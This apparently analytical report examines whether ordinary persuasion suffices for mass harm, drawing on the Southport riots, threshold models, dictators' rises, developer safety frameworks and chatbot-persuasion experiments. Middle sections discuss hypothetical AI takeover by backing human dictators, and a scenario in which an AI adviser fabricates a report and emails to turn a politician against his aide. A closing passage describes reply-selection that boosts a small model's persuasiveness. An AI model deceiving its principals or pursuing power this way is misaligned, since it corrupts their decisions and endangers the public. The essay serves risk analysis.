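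At about 19:45 on 30 July, about 27 hours after the name appeared on X, a crowd in Southport was fighting the police and attacking the local mosque. The next evening, crowds gathered outside hotels in Manchester and Aldershot. On 1 August a judge allowed the press to name the suspect as Axel Rudakubana, who was born in Britain to Rwandan parents. Some of the worst violence came after that, on the weekend of 3 and 4 August, when rioters attacked hotels housing asylum seekers.

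Between 29 July and 9 August, false or unfounded claims about the attacker received 155 million impressions on X. An impression is one display of a post on a screen, so a person who scrolled past ten such posts counts ten times. The UK Parliament committee also cites a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people for the false name. That figure is the combined follower count of everyone who used the name, which greatly exaggerates the likely audience. According to the same press analysis, the name was seen only about 420,000 times across social media. If these figures are roughly right, far more people saw the general claim that the attacker was a Muslim or a migrant than saw the name.

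Official bodies have differed on how much this mattered. The UK Parliament committee said it had received "overwhelming evidence" that online activity, including algorithms that recommended harmful posts, played a key part in driving the violence. People used social media both to spread claims and to organise, coordinating some of the disorder in closed groups on Telegram and WhatsApp. Ofcom, the communications regulator, also pointed to recommendation algorithms, according to UK Parliament's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms*. However, much of the committee's evidence came from organisations that study or campaign against online harm, and its figures on what people could see online don't establish what made anyone riot.

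The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, was more cautious in *An inspection of the police response to the public disorder*, concluding that no single factor caused the disorder. Its inspectors drew on more than 210 interviews and focus groups, mostly with police officers and staff. They named deprivation, economic decline, decisions on migration and asylum, and falling trust in the police among the main reasons. They also thought the volume and speed of online posts had acted as a "call to arms" for disillusioned people. They found no conclusive or compelling evidence that any group had planned and coordinated the disorder as a whole. Most participants lived locally, and many had no earlier convictions for similar offences.

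Of the 1,804 people arrested, 147 (about 8%) were children. HMICFRS quotes the Children's Commissioner for England, whose office talked to some of the children involved. Many described a split-second decision to see what was going on, and others wanted to get back at the police. The commissioner concluded that these conversations did not support the common view that misinformation or racism had drawn young people in. But children were only a small share of those arrested, and someone facing punishment may rather admit to curiosity than to hatred. Even if the children were telling the truth, the people who started the crowd they joined may have had different reasons.

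### How one person can decide whether a crowd forms

A boy who goes to see what is happening and then throws a brick is responding to the people around him. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives a simple model of decisions like his. The costs and benefits of joining a riot depend on how many others are rioting, partly because the police can arrest one person more easily than a hundred. A person's threshold is how many others must join before the benefits of joining outweigh the costs for that person.

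Suppose there are 100 people in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, which makes two, enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

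If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to riot. Granovetter pointed out that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

Let *N*(*x*) be the number of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. When *x* people are rioting, everyone counted in *N*(*x*) is willing to riot, so the crowd grows as long as *N*(*x*) is greater than *x* and stops when the two are equal. In the first crowd, *N*(*x*) is *x* + 1 for every *x* from 0 to 99, so the riot grows until all 100 people have joined. In the altered crowd, *N*(1) is only 1, so the riot stops growing at one person.

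Some further changes, invented for this purpose, show how little the average threshold reveals about the outcome.

| Crowd of 100 | Average threshold | Number who riot |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 0 to 99 | 49.50 | 100 |
| Same, but one threshold rises from 1 to 2 | 49.51 | 1 |
| The altered crowd, after a message halves the thresholds of the 50 most reluctant people | 30.89 | 1 |
| The altered crowd, after a different message lowers every threshold above 0 by one | 48.52 | 100 |

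The message in the third row makes half the crowd much readier to riot, but nothing happens because those people are still waiting for others. The message in the last row hardly changes anyone, but it creates a second rioter and then everybody joins. Most persuasion experiments report an average shift in opinion. If people's decisions to act depend on one another in this way, a small average shift could set off a riot and a large one could have no visible effect, so the average can neither establish nor rule out mass harm. A manipulator would also find this hard to exploit, since nobody can know a crowd's thresholds beforehand.

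A man's opinions are also distinct from his threshold for joining in. He may become more hostile to asylum seekers and still stay at home because he is afraid of prison. Other people's participation can matter to him for several reasons, including the wish to belong to a cause and the habit of judging its chances by how many have joined (*Threshold models of social influence*, 2009). A false belief may lower his threshold by making him angrier, or a rumour that thousands are on their way may persuade him that it has already been met. The police can have the opposite effect. HMICFRS said that quick arrests and sentences in August 2024 "undoubtedly had a deterrent effect". We would expect this from the model, but the inspectors had no comparison with places where courts moved slowly.

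Real crowds are probably less fragile than the one in the example. People don't follow their thresholds exactly, and someone who normally waits for two others will sometimes join after seeing one. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little of this randomness can make collective behaviour more predictable, because the outcome depends less on small differences in who is present. In the altered crowd, one impulsive person could close the gap and restart the process. They also examined when a group with little interest in acting unexpectedly acts anyway. Their work weakens the claim that a single person's threshold usually decides the outcome, but the average threshold can still be misleading.

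### Do false beliefs cause violence or excuse it?

The threshold model assumes that people have reasons to act but doesn't explain where those reasons come from. In *Do Cultural Misbeliefs Cause Costly Behavior?* (2022), the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Sacha Altay argue that widely shared falsehoods, such as rumours and conspiracy theories, rarely cause costly behaviour directly. They argue that people often adopt these beliefs to justify what they already wanted to do.

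Mercier and Altay's argument depends on a distinction between intuitive and reflective beliefs. Someone who *intuitively* believes there is a snake under the bed will not put a hand there. Someone who holds a belief *reflectively* may defend it sincerely in conversation without letting it affect much else. Mercier and Altay think most popular falsehoods are held reflectively. In 2016, many Americans said they believed politicians were abusing children in a pizzeria in Washington. If they had believed this the way they would believe a report about their own neighbour, some of them would probably have attempted a rescue. One man did go there with a rifle, while others left bad reviews of the restaurant online.

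Mercier and Altay also note that different cultures justify similar behaviour with different falsehoods. If crowds attack minorities in one country over a story about stolen children and in another over a story about poisoned wells, perhaps neither story causes the attacks. If a government suppressed one story, another might take its place.

Of the three cases here, Southport fits this account best. Hostility to immigrants and distrust of the police existed before the murders, and there had been serious disorder in several parts of Britain since 2021, so the false name could not have created any of these. The violence also grew after the court released the real name, which is hard to explain if the rioters were acting mainly on a mistake about who the killer was. Some may not have heard or believed the correction, but others probably did not care.

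The Indian killings involved both pretext and belief. A man who uses a kidnapping rumour against an old enemy still needs the rest of the crowd to believe it, or at least to act as though they do. Police in Assam said that a local man who had quarrelled with Das and Nath telephoned ahead and told villagers that the two were escaping with a stolen child. If that is right, the rumour was a pretext for him, but most of the people waiting in Panijuri had never met the victims and had no quarrel with them. It is hard to see why they would have attacked two passing visitors without believing something of the kind. They seem to have held the belief intuitively, in Mercier and Altay's sense, since they behaved much as frightened parents would if a kidnapper really were coming.

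The cattle-killing is the hardest case for Mercier and Altay's view. Cattle were the Xhosa's wealth and much of their food, and hardly anyone can have wanted to starve. Some people had other reasons to go along: their herds were sick, their chief had given an order, or their neighbours would blame them for the delay. These reasons made it easier to obey and may explain why many people who had doubts killed their cattle anyway. But the chief and the neighbours pressed for the slaughter because they expected the dead to return. It is not clear what other than the prophecy would have led so many households to destroy their cattle and their corn at the same time. Mercier and Altay say only that such beliefs *rarely* lead people to do things that leave them worse off, so one disaster does not refute them, though it does show that the rare cases can be enormous.

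Some experimental evidence also links false beliefs to real sacrifice. In *When Superstition Outperforms Truth*, Hajikhameneh (2026) studied groups in which participants passed beliefs on to those who came after them. People who held a false belief passed on this way were more likely to make sacrifices, and their groups contributed the most to a shared good. The stakes were tiny compared with a family's herd, and people inclined to make sacrifices may also adopt such beliefs more readily. In this experiment, too, the false belief was associated with co-operation rather than violence.

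Even where hostility came first, a false belief can affect who gets hurt and when. People who resent immigrants could act against many targets on many different days, but they usually do nothing. The false claim that a Muslim had murdered three children in Southport gave them a reason to gather at a particular mosque on a particular evening. Under the threshold model, fifty angry people in one street may be enough to draw in another hundred, but they would never see one another if each went out on a different night. RTLM's announcers did something similar when they named people and places to attack.

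The effect of the false claim in Southport depends on what would have happened without it. The murders were horrifying and would have drawn angry crowds anyway. Once the press reported that the killer's parents came from Rwanda, some people might have used that as a reason to attack asylum seekers' hotels. It would have been a much weaker reason to attack a mosque, since nothing suggested that he was a Muslim acting on behalf of his religion.

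## Whether ordinary persuasive skill is enough for mass harm

Nongqawuse was about 15, and most people who forwarded kidnapping warnings in India were worried relatives and neighbours. If people with no special gift for persuasion could help cause so many deaths, an AI system might not need one either. But writers who make this argument about AI usually start with dictators. In his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander called Hitler a lower bound on the harm a superintelligent persuader could do. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a hypothetical AI that takes power by helping ambitious people take over a nation.

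Neither writer sets the argument out in steps, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Some people have gained enough power to cause mass harm, and they gained it mainly by persuading others.
2. An AI system could persuade as well as those people did.
3. The system, or the people it works through, could also obtain whatever else those people had, such as money, armed followers and a crisis.
4. Defences that failed against those people would fail against the system too.

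The essayist has in mind an AI that intends to get rid of humanity once it has the factories and weapons to manage without people. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build such things, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb, so the essayist thinks a dictator's power would be enough. Mass harm in general takes much less power. RTLM's radio announcers helped incite the Rwandan genocide without ruling the country.

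History shows that ordinary persuasive skill can be enough for mass harm when conditions are right. Estimating the risk also requires knowing how often it is enough.

### What else the dictators had

Hitler's career is a rough test of how much his skill mattered, because the same speaker had very different results in different years. His attempt to seize power in Munich in 1923 collapsed within a day or so, and he went to prison. In the 1928 election his party won less than 3% of the vote. Four years later, amid mass unemployment, it won 37%. His oratory may have improved in the meantime, but hardly enough to explain that increase. Even then he had no majority, and President Hindenburg made him chancellor on the advice of conservatives who expected to control him.

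The other two men the essayist names, Lenin and Bonaparte, relied more on force. Lenin's Bolsheviks took the Russian capital with armed men in 1917, won about a quarter of the vote in the election that followed, and shut down the elected assembly after a single sitting. Bonaparte was a general whose soldiers cleared the legislature in 1799. All three men had to persuade people to follow them, but "mainly by persuading others" overstates the role of persuasion in how they came to power.

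The forum essay ranking degrees of persuasive power makes a similar point about Rasputin. His hold on the Russian royal couple depended on their belief that he could heal their son, and rivals who were less impressed murdered him. According to the essay, copying Mao's skill probably wouldn't produce a thousand Chairman Maos.

The famous cases also leave out the people who tried and failed. As an invented example, suppose that over a century a million people try to lead a political movement, 10,000 of them have a dictator's skill at persuasion, and ten of the million take power.

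| | With the gift | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| People who try | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| People who take power | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of success | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 198,000 |

Someone who reads only about the ten dictators will see that half of them had a gift shared by just 1% of the million people. The gift multiplied a person's chances by 99, yet 1,999 of every 2,000 gifted people still failed. The essayist argues that dictators cannot have been merely lucky, because an explicit and ruthless desire for power is rare in the population and much less rare among dictators. That inference is reasonable, and it is compatible with any one person having a tiny chance of success. Nobody has a list of everyone who tried, so the real odds could be far better or far worse than these.

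### Whether many attempts can replace luck

The essayist concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, so the AI would back many of them. If each attempt has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ. This is about 63% for 2,000 attempts and 95% for 6,000.

Real attempts are probably not independent. Suppose a takeover of a country is possible only in a crisis, a crisis occurs in one year out of a hundred, and each attempt during a crisis has a 5% chance of success. The average chance per attempt is still 1 in 2,000. But because every attempt fails in a year without a crisis, 2,000 attempts in a randomly chosen year now have only about a 1% chance of producing a dictator, and 60 attempts would have almost the same chance.

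In that situation, waiting helps more than multiplying attempts. A system that kept trying for twenty years would have about an 18% chance of meeting at least one crisis, and one that worked in many countries might meet one sooner. The essayist also argues this, noting that Lenin failed for years until the First World War gave him an opening, and that an AI could likewise fail for years before getting one. Much of Leninism is advice on how to make a stable society unstable. AI might also cause the crisis itself, for instance through mass unemployment. The essay is strongest when it argues from circumstances rather than skill. The essayist's further claim that a smarter system needs less luck is weaker because it abandons the premise of ordinary human ability.

 

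The portfolio also depends on several assumptions that the essayist doesn't test. Finding and backing willing people must take few resources. Early progress must predict later success, or the AI would drop the wrong people. Failed attempts must not alert the police, journalists and rival parties. And the winner must keep obeying the AI that helped him, as Hindenburg's advisers wrongly expected Hitler to obey them. The essayist thinks AI surveillance would help future dictators control their subordinates. That surveillance would help the AI control the dictator only if the AI ran it.

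Crises also attract human contenders. In the example, once sixty of them are active, there is about a 95% chance that somebody takes power even without AI backing. AI would then mostly affect who wins, which could matter enormously if the winner answered to a hostile AI, but much less if he were another human dictator.

### How persuasive the best humans are

The forum ranking of persuasive ability starts below the ordinary human level and rises through the good car salesman to the charismatic leader, who can get people to devote their lives to a cause. The next level is "hypnotic" persuasion, and the top is complete control of behaviour. The claim that ordinary persuasive skill is enough for mass harm requires no more than the charismatic leader's level. The forum poster would be surprised if AI became more persuasive than a charismatic leader who could address a great many people individually.

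Even a salesman's level of persuasion is harder for an AI to reach than it seems, because people often persuade by offering something in return. A salesman can offer a car, and an employer can offer money and status. A chatbot starts with none of these, and closing a laptop is easier than walking away from a family member. But most people spend less than 1% of their time learning to persuade, so an AI that trained more might surpass them. An AI that ran a company or a government unusually well could also gain influence through its results.

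The blogger nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but saw no reason to think it could build a "super-cult" that would attract people who normally avoid cults. Alexander replied that the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks the most extreme case so far is also the limit. He gave the example of Socrates, who might have taken the coldest day in Athens for the lowest possible temperature. Alexander also denied that Hubbard was the most extreme case. He ranked Hitler higher, saying that Hitler joined a party of 55 members and was dictator about ten years later (it was closer to thirteen). He ranked Muhammad higher still, calling him a genius at creating movements, though he did not accuse him of manipulation.

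Alexander is right that nobody has shown human ability to be the limit. But his ladder ranks people by the size of their following, which depends on circumstances as well as skill. He anticipates this objection and answers that racism and discontent have existed everywhere, while there has been only one Hitler. We would also expect only one if Hitler's rise took a rare combination of skill and circumstances. Discontent has also varied, as the jump from 3% to 37% suggests. In any case, ordinary persuasive skill could be enough for mass harm even if Alexander is wrong. Nostalgebraist had already granted that an AI might match Hubbard, and whether that is enough depends on how much harm someone like Hubbard can do.

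Another forum writer suggests that an AI could persuade more people than any one human by combining human skills. Any one salesman or cult leader fails with most people, but most people may be susceptible to somebody. Suppose ten persuaders each succeed with 10% of the population. If their audiences don't overlap at all, a system with all ten styles could win over everyone. If people's responses to the different persuaders are unrelated, it could win over about 65%. If the same 10% fall for all ten, it does no better than a single persuader. The writer gives no data to show which case is closest to the truth. A system that told different people different things would also have to keep them from comparing what they had heard.

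Some writers count blackmail, bribery and drugs as "superpersuasion". That makes it easier to argue that superpersuasion could cause mass harm, but most of the added power then comes from threats and payments, which need resources that persuasive skill doesn't supply.

### Whom people trust

The essayist's friend in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expected societies to push back and compared power to an efficient market, in which few easy ways to gain influence remain. Hugo Mercier argues that individuals resist too, because they are not generally gullible. They compare a claim with what they already believe, and they consider whether its source is competent and has their interests at heart. On this view, mass persuasion mostly fails, and succeeds mainly when it tells people what they were ready to hear. The German radio evidence fits this view, since Nazi broadcasts worked best where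 anti-Semitism was already strong.

A system that people have good reason to trust could pass those checks. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI adviser has been right about almost everything. When he ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill, his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now it tells him that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining him. A think-tank report and many emails from constituents seem to confirm this, but the AI fabricated the report and some of the emails. When he asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives him the weakest arguments available.

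According to the essay, an AI could get most people to do something *slightly* crazy, and this would be enough for mass harm, though it probably couldn't convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. Persuading the politician in the essay's story doesn't take brilliant rhetoric, because the accusation is plausible and he has every incentive to believe a source that has served him well. Politicians who double-check everything may lose to those who don't.

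This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on Mercier's checks, because the politician applies them properly and still reaches the wrong answer. But in the story, the AI outperforms people at every job they can do remotely. Its persuasive skill may be ordinary, but the politician trusts it because its competence is far beyond human. The accused adviser would also defend himself, and a rival AI might expose the lie. The author answers that people often cling to false beliefs when others correct them, and that different AI systems might collude or never get the chance to check one another. Those answers are plausible for some offices and some AI systems, but the essay doesn't show how many.

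Slightly crazy acts, such as a politician dismissing a loyal adviser, add up to mass harm only if a great many people commit them or the few who do hold unusual power. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests the heads of AI companies as targets, because their models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to close to a billion people. Persuading one such person might cause more harm than persuading a large crowd, although colleagues, boards and governments can overrule a chief executive.

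### The case for worrying about modest improvements

The AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Beth Barnes wrote about persuasion before ChatGPT existed, and their arguments don't require AI to match a dictator's persuasive skill. Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools and defences against them to improve together gradually, leaving societies only somewhat worse at working out what is true. He thought even this could make wars and revolutions more likely and the dangers of AI harder to notice.

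One of Kokotajlo's examples is a tool that makes a group's ideas spread 10% better. Suppose each new believer normally convinces one other person, so each round of recruits is the same size. If each convinces 1.1 people instead, the twentieth round after the first is 6.7 times as large as the first. This assumes that rival groups don't have the same tool and that the supply of receptive people doesn't run out. Kokotajlo accepted that equal access might leave the balance between ideologies unchanged, but he expected access to be unequal because large movements have more money and data. He feared a world with fewer and stronger ideologies, and gave a 5% chance that this problem is more important than AI alignment.

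Barnes was more sceptical about existing mass persuasion. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and she argued that evolution should have made people hard for untrusted strangers to manipulate. She thought mass persuasion was limited by how much personal attention each person could get. A spouse probably influences someone's opinions far more than an advertisement does, but no campaign can give every voter a relationship that close. An AI companion would need only human-level skill to be as influential as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner.

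She gave a 30% chance that such companions would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave a 15% chance for a system that could win the trust of half the people who talked to it, even after a warning that it might lie. She called these numbers "very made-up", and judged the threat overall to be perhaps a tenth as large as the usual scenarios in which AI systems pursue their own goals.

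Barnes also estimated what it might cost to train a persuasive system. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who then report their opinions. This answers the common objection that developers cannot train for persuasion because they have no scalable way to measure it. It only partly answers a harder objection that Barnes raises herself, which is that what people say just after a conversation may not be what they believe or do a month later.

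Both writers are in effect arguing for the addition claim. They expect harm because AI would make scarce things, such as personal attention or careful testing of messages, much easier to provide. Neither had measurements of how much difference that would make.

### What developers' thresholds measure

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and define what a model must be able to do before special safeguards apply. OpenAI's first framework included persuasion. thezvi recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a model reached the "Critical" level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. No demagogue in history would have met that standard, but Critical was the highest of four levels, and a lower one might have covered a model as persuasive as a gifted politician.

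The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops persuasion. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk must also be plausible, measurable, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI says persuasion does not fit the criteria but does not say which ones it fails. Lack of severity can hardly be the only reason if the Rwandan radio station RTLM caused anything like 50,000 deaths.

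A risk passes the "net new" test only if nobody could already bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021 and without advanced AI. Stronger evidence that human persuasion is enough for mass harm therefore makes it easier to argue that AI persuasion adds nothing new. But the test also takes account of scale, cost and who is acting, so it would count as new if AI let one person with a laptop do what RTLM needed a radio station and a friendly government to do.

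OpenAI now deals with persuasion through other measures, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists as its published guidelines for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company may now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Thezvi agreed that society has to respond but did not think this excused OpenAI. In practice, the framework does not require OpenAI to hold back a model for being too persuasive, though it can require this for other dangers. For example, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) applies the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity to OpenAI's Astra model.

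By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a level for "harmful manipulation", which the company calls exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so this is close to a threshold for added risk. Google DeepMind (2026) also describes experiments that make a similar comparison, assigning people at random to an AI model or to a condition without AI, then measuring their beliefs and behaviour.

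A threshold set at superhuman skill would miss most of the dangers described here, such as a model with ordinary persuasive skill and a government behind it, or a trusted assistant that tells one plausible lie. A threshold at ordinary human skill would include harmless chatbots along with dangerous ones. Google DeepMind's wording avoids both problems because it is based on harm, but the word "substantially" could still exclude a model that influences each of a hundred million people only slightly.

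Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for models at this level, partly because it expects the harm to come slowly and society to be able to defend itself. This is the friend's view of power again, and it is more convincing for a gradual change in opinion than for a riot. The company also considers what other companies' models can do when deciding whether to release its own. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, it reasons, one more release probably adds little risk. But ten companies could each say this about the other nine, even if their ten models together added a great deal of risk.

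## How persuasive one conversation with an AI is, compared with people

Most attempts to change how people vote have very little effect. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in which American campaigns canvassed, phoned, wrote to or advertised to some voters and left others alone. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

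That result is a poor baseline for judging AI experiments. Field experiments include people who threw the leaflet away, and they often measure opinions long after the contact. Most AI experiments pay people to pay attention and question them minutes later. Human persuasion also works much better under those conditions. In one experiment described below, a video of a minute or less raised support for a policy by 13.5 points. Some human conversations work in the field too, and Broockman and Kalla found in 2016 that doorstep conversations with canvassers could durably reduce prejudice against transgender people. To find out what AI adds, researchers need to test AI and human persuaders on the same kind of people, in the same setting.

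### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Experiments used to find AI about as persuasive as people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with about 54,000 participants. AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing people's intentions. Most of those AI systems were far less capable than current chatbots.

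In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested newer models during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 0 to 100 scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters less than half as far towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved closer to 10 points. American voters may have moved less because they had been hearing about Trump for years.

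Lin and colleagues concluded that the chatbots were more persuasive than typical video advertisements, but they took the figures for advertisements from earlier studies with different participants and settings. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots and video more directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025, they randomly assigned Americans to watch an unrelated video, watch a 30 to 60 second video of a person arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, or discuss that policy with one of four chatbots. The video arguing for the policy raised the share of people who supported it by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised that share by 20.3 points on average.

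In the same team's 2025 experiment on this policy, an older chatbot and a three-minute human video each raised support by about 13 points. The shorter video did about as well as the three-minute one, which suggests that the chatbots now outperform the video because the models improved, rather than because the shorter video was less persuasive. The samples differed, so this comparison is only rough.

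The evidence on a second issue, the minimum wage, is weaker. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so the researchers took an estimate from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. The estimated effect was 5.9 points for the human advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots. In November 2025 they ran another test on four models, without a human comparison. On average across both sides of both issues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people from supporting a policy to not supporting it, or the reverse. The figure was 15.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5, 14.7% for Google's Gemini 3 and 11.8% for xAI's Grok 4.

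A chat also takes more of a person's time than a short video. In the first of these experiments, the typical conversation lasted seven turns and the chatbot wrote 614 words. A campaign that can hold someone's attention for only thirty seconds would learn little from this comparison.

### Chatbots against experienced persuaders

A human in conversation is a harder test for AI than an advertisement, because a human can answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The researchers came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

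In the first three experiments, participants in Britain rated their agreement with one of ten policy stances, exchanged messages with either a person or an AI model, and rated the stance again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI model about something other than politics.

To find good human opponents, the researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 people recruited online and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which stances they could argue best and were paid to research them. The tournament winners and the debaters earned more per conversation the more persuasive they were relative to the AI, and the best performers in every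 expert group could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Experience or preparation | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Nearly nine years of competition, eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

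Skill and preparation helped, since the debaters moved people almost twice as far as the laypeople. But the AI models were more persuasive than every group. Among participants who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. The most persuasive individual moved people an estimated 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI average in the same experiments.

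Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved by only 1 point, which could be due to chance. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after.

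### The test at human speed

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half. The AI wrote 294 words and began replying in under a second. To find out how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. The models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of a little under 2 points either way.

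At the same length and speed, the AI argued about as well as a coached champion debater. The rest of its lead seems to come from how much it can write. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. Participants also rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how enjoyable and understanding it was fell only about half as much.

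The number of claims may not be the whole explanation, because the slowed AI also sent shorter messages and replied later. A reader may take a long, instant answer as a sign of expertise without weighing each claim in it. The researchers also considered whether rapid messages leave people less time to think of objections. If so, we might expect the AI's effect to fade faster than the humans', but it did not.

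Whether AI persuasion is superhuman depends on the task. These models did better than any group of people in the study at changing a stranger's mind in a text chat. Their advantage would probably be smaller over the telephone, where nobody can take in 294 words at a time. The experiment also kept people from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply, and a campaign worker with prepared answers could reply much faster than the debaters did. The study did not include politicians or experienced salespeople, or anyone trying to persuade a friend.

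Real chatbots aren't limited to human writing speed, though, so the result offers little reassurance to someone in a text conversation with one. The comparison is also with world champions, and few campaigns could recruit them to do their messaging. A campaign that replaced ordinary volunteers with AI would gain something closer to the 8-point lead that AI had over laypeople.

### Donations, and what was left months later

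Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment measured whether people gave away money, because changing a number on a survey is easy. They worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected over £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked either with one of 18 of the firm's canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. Participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

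Compared with a control group that had an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Most of the AI's lead came from people giving more, and a smaller part from more people donating. This shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond what people say they believe to what they do. But the participants were donating from a bonus they had just received. It would take much more to persuade someone to set up a monthly payment, and more still to persuade them to join a riot. The canvassers were also typing, without the face-to-face contact their job normally involves.

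The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. The 2,782 people who answered from the first three experiments had had their conversations five to ten months earlier, and most of the effect on them had disappeared.

| | Straight after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |
| AI's lead | 5.6 points | 1.5 points |

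The remaining human effect is too small to distinguish from zero, while the AI's is just large enough to detect. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, and people who return for a survey months later may differ from those who don't, although the AI still led on attitudes after adjustment for this.

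Earlier experiments had shorter follow-ups. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues had found that about two-fifths remained after about five weeks. In the 2026 study, about 14% remained after ten months, whereas almost nothing would have remained if the effect had kept shrinking by three-fifths every month. The fading therefore seems to slow down, although the studies used different models and issues.

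A chatbot that persuades people a week before an election could therefore affect how they vote, even if they have changed their minds back by the following summer. Similarly, people have to be angry for only an evening to riot. Changing a population's beliefs for years would be harder, because a single conversation has so little lasting effect. Campaigners would have to repeat the conversations, and these experiments do not show whether the effect builds up with repetition.

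### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 AI models in arguments over 707 British political issues. It is large enough to help show which features of a model matter. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions. They used software to check 466,769 factual claims, and professional fact-checkers reviewed a sample.

The researchers first confirmed that AI is more persuasive in a conversation than in a single message. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 3 points more. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their study was smaller and less able to detect small differences, which may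 explain why the results differ.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training. Later training could matter more. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, although they are thought to be the same size. The researchers also trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. This let a model small enough to run on a laptop match the older GPT-4o. A group without the money to build a leading model could use this method, and the safeguards on a company's own chatbot would not stop them. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

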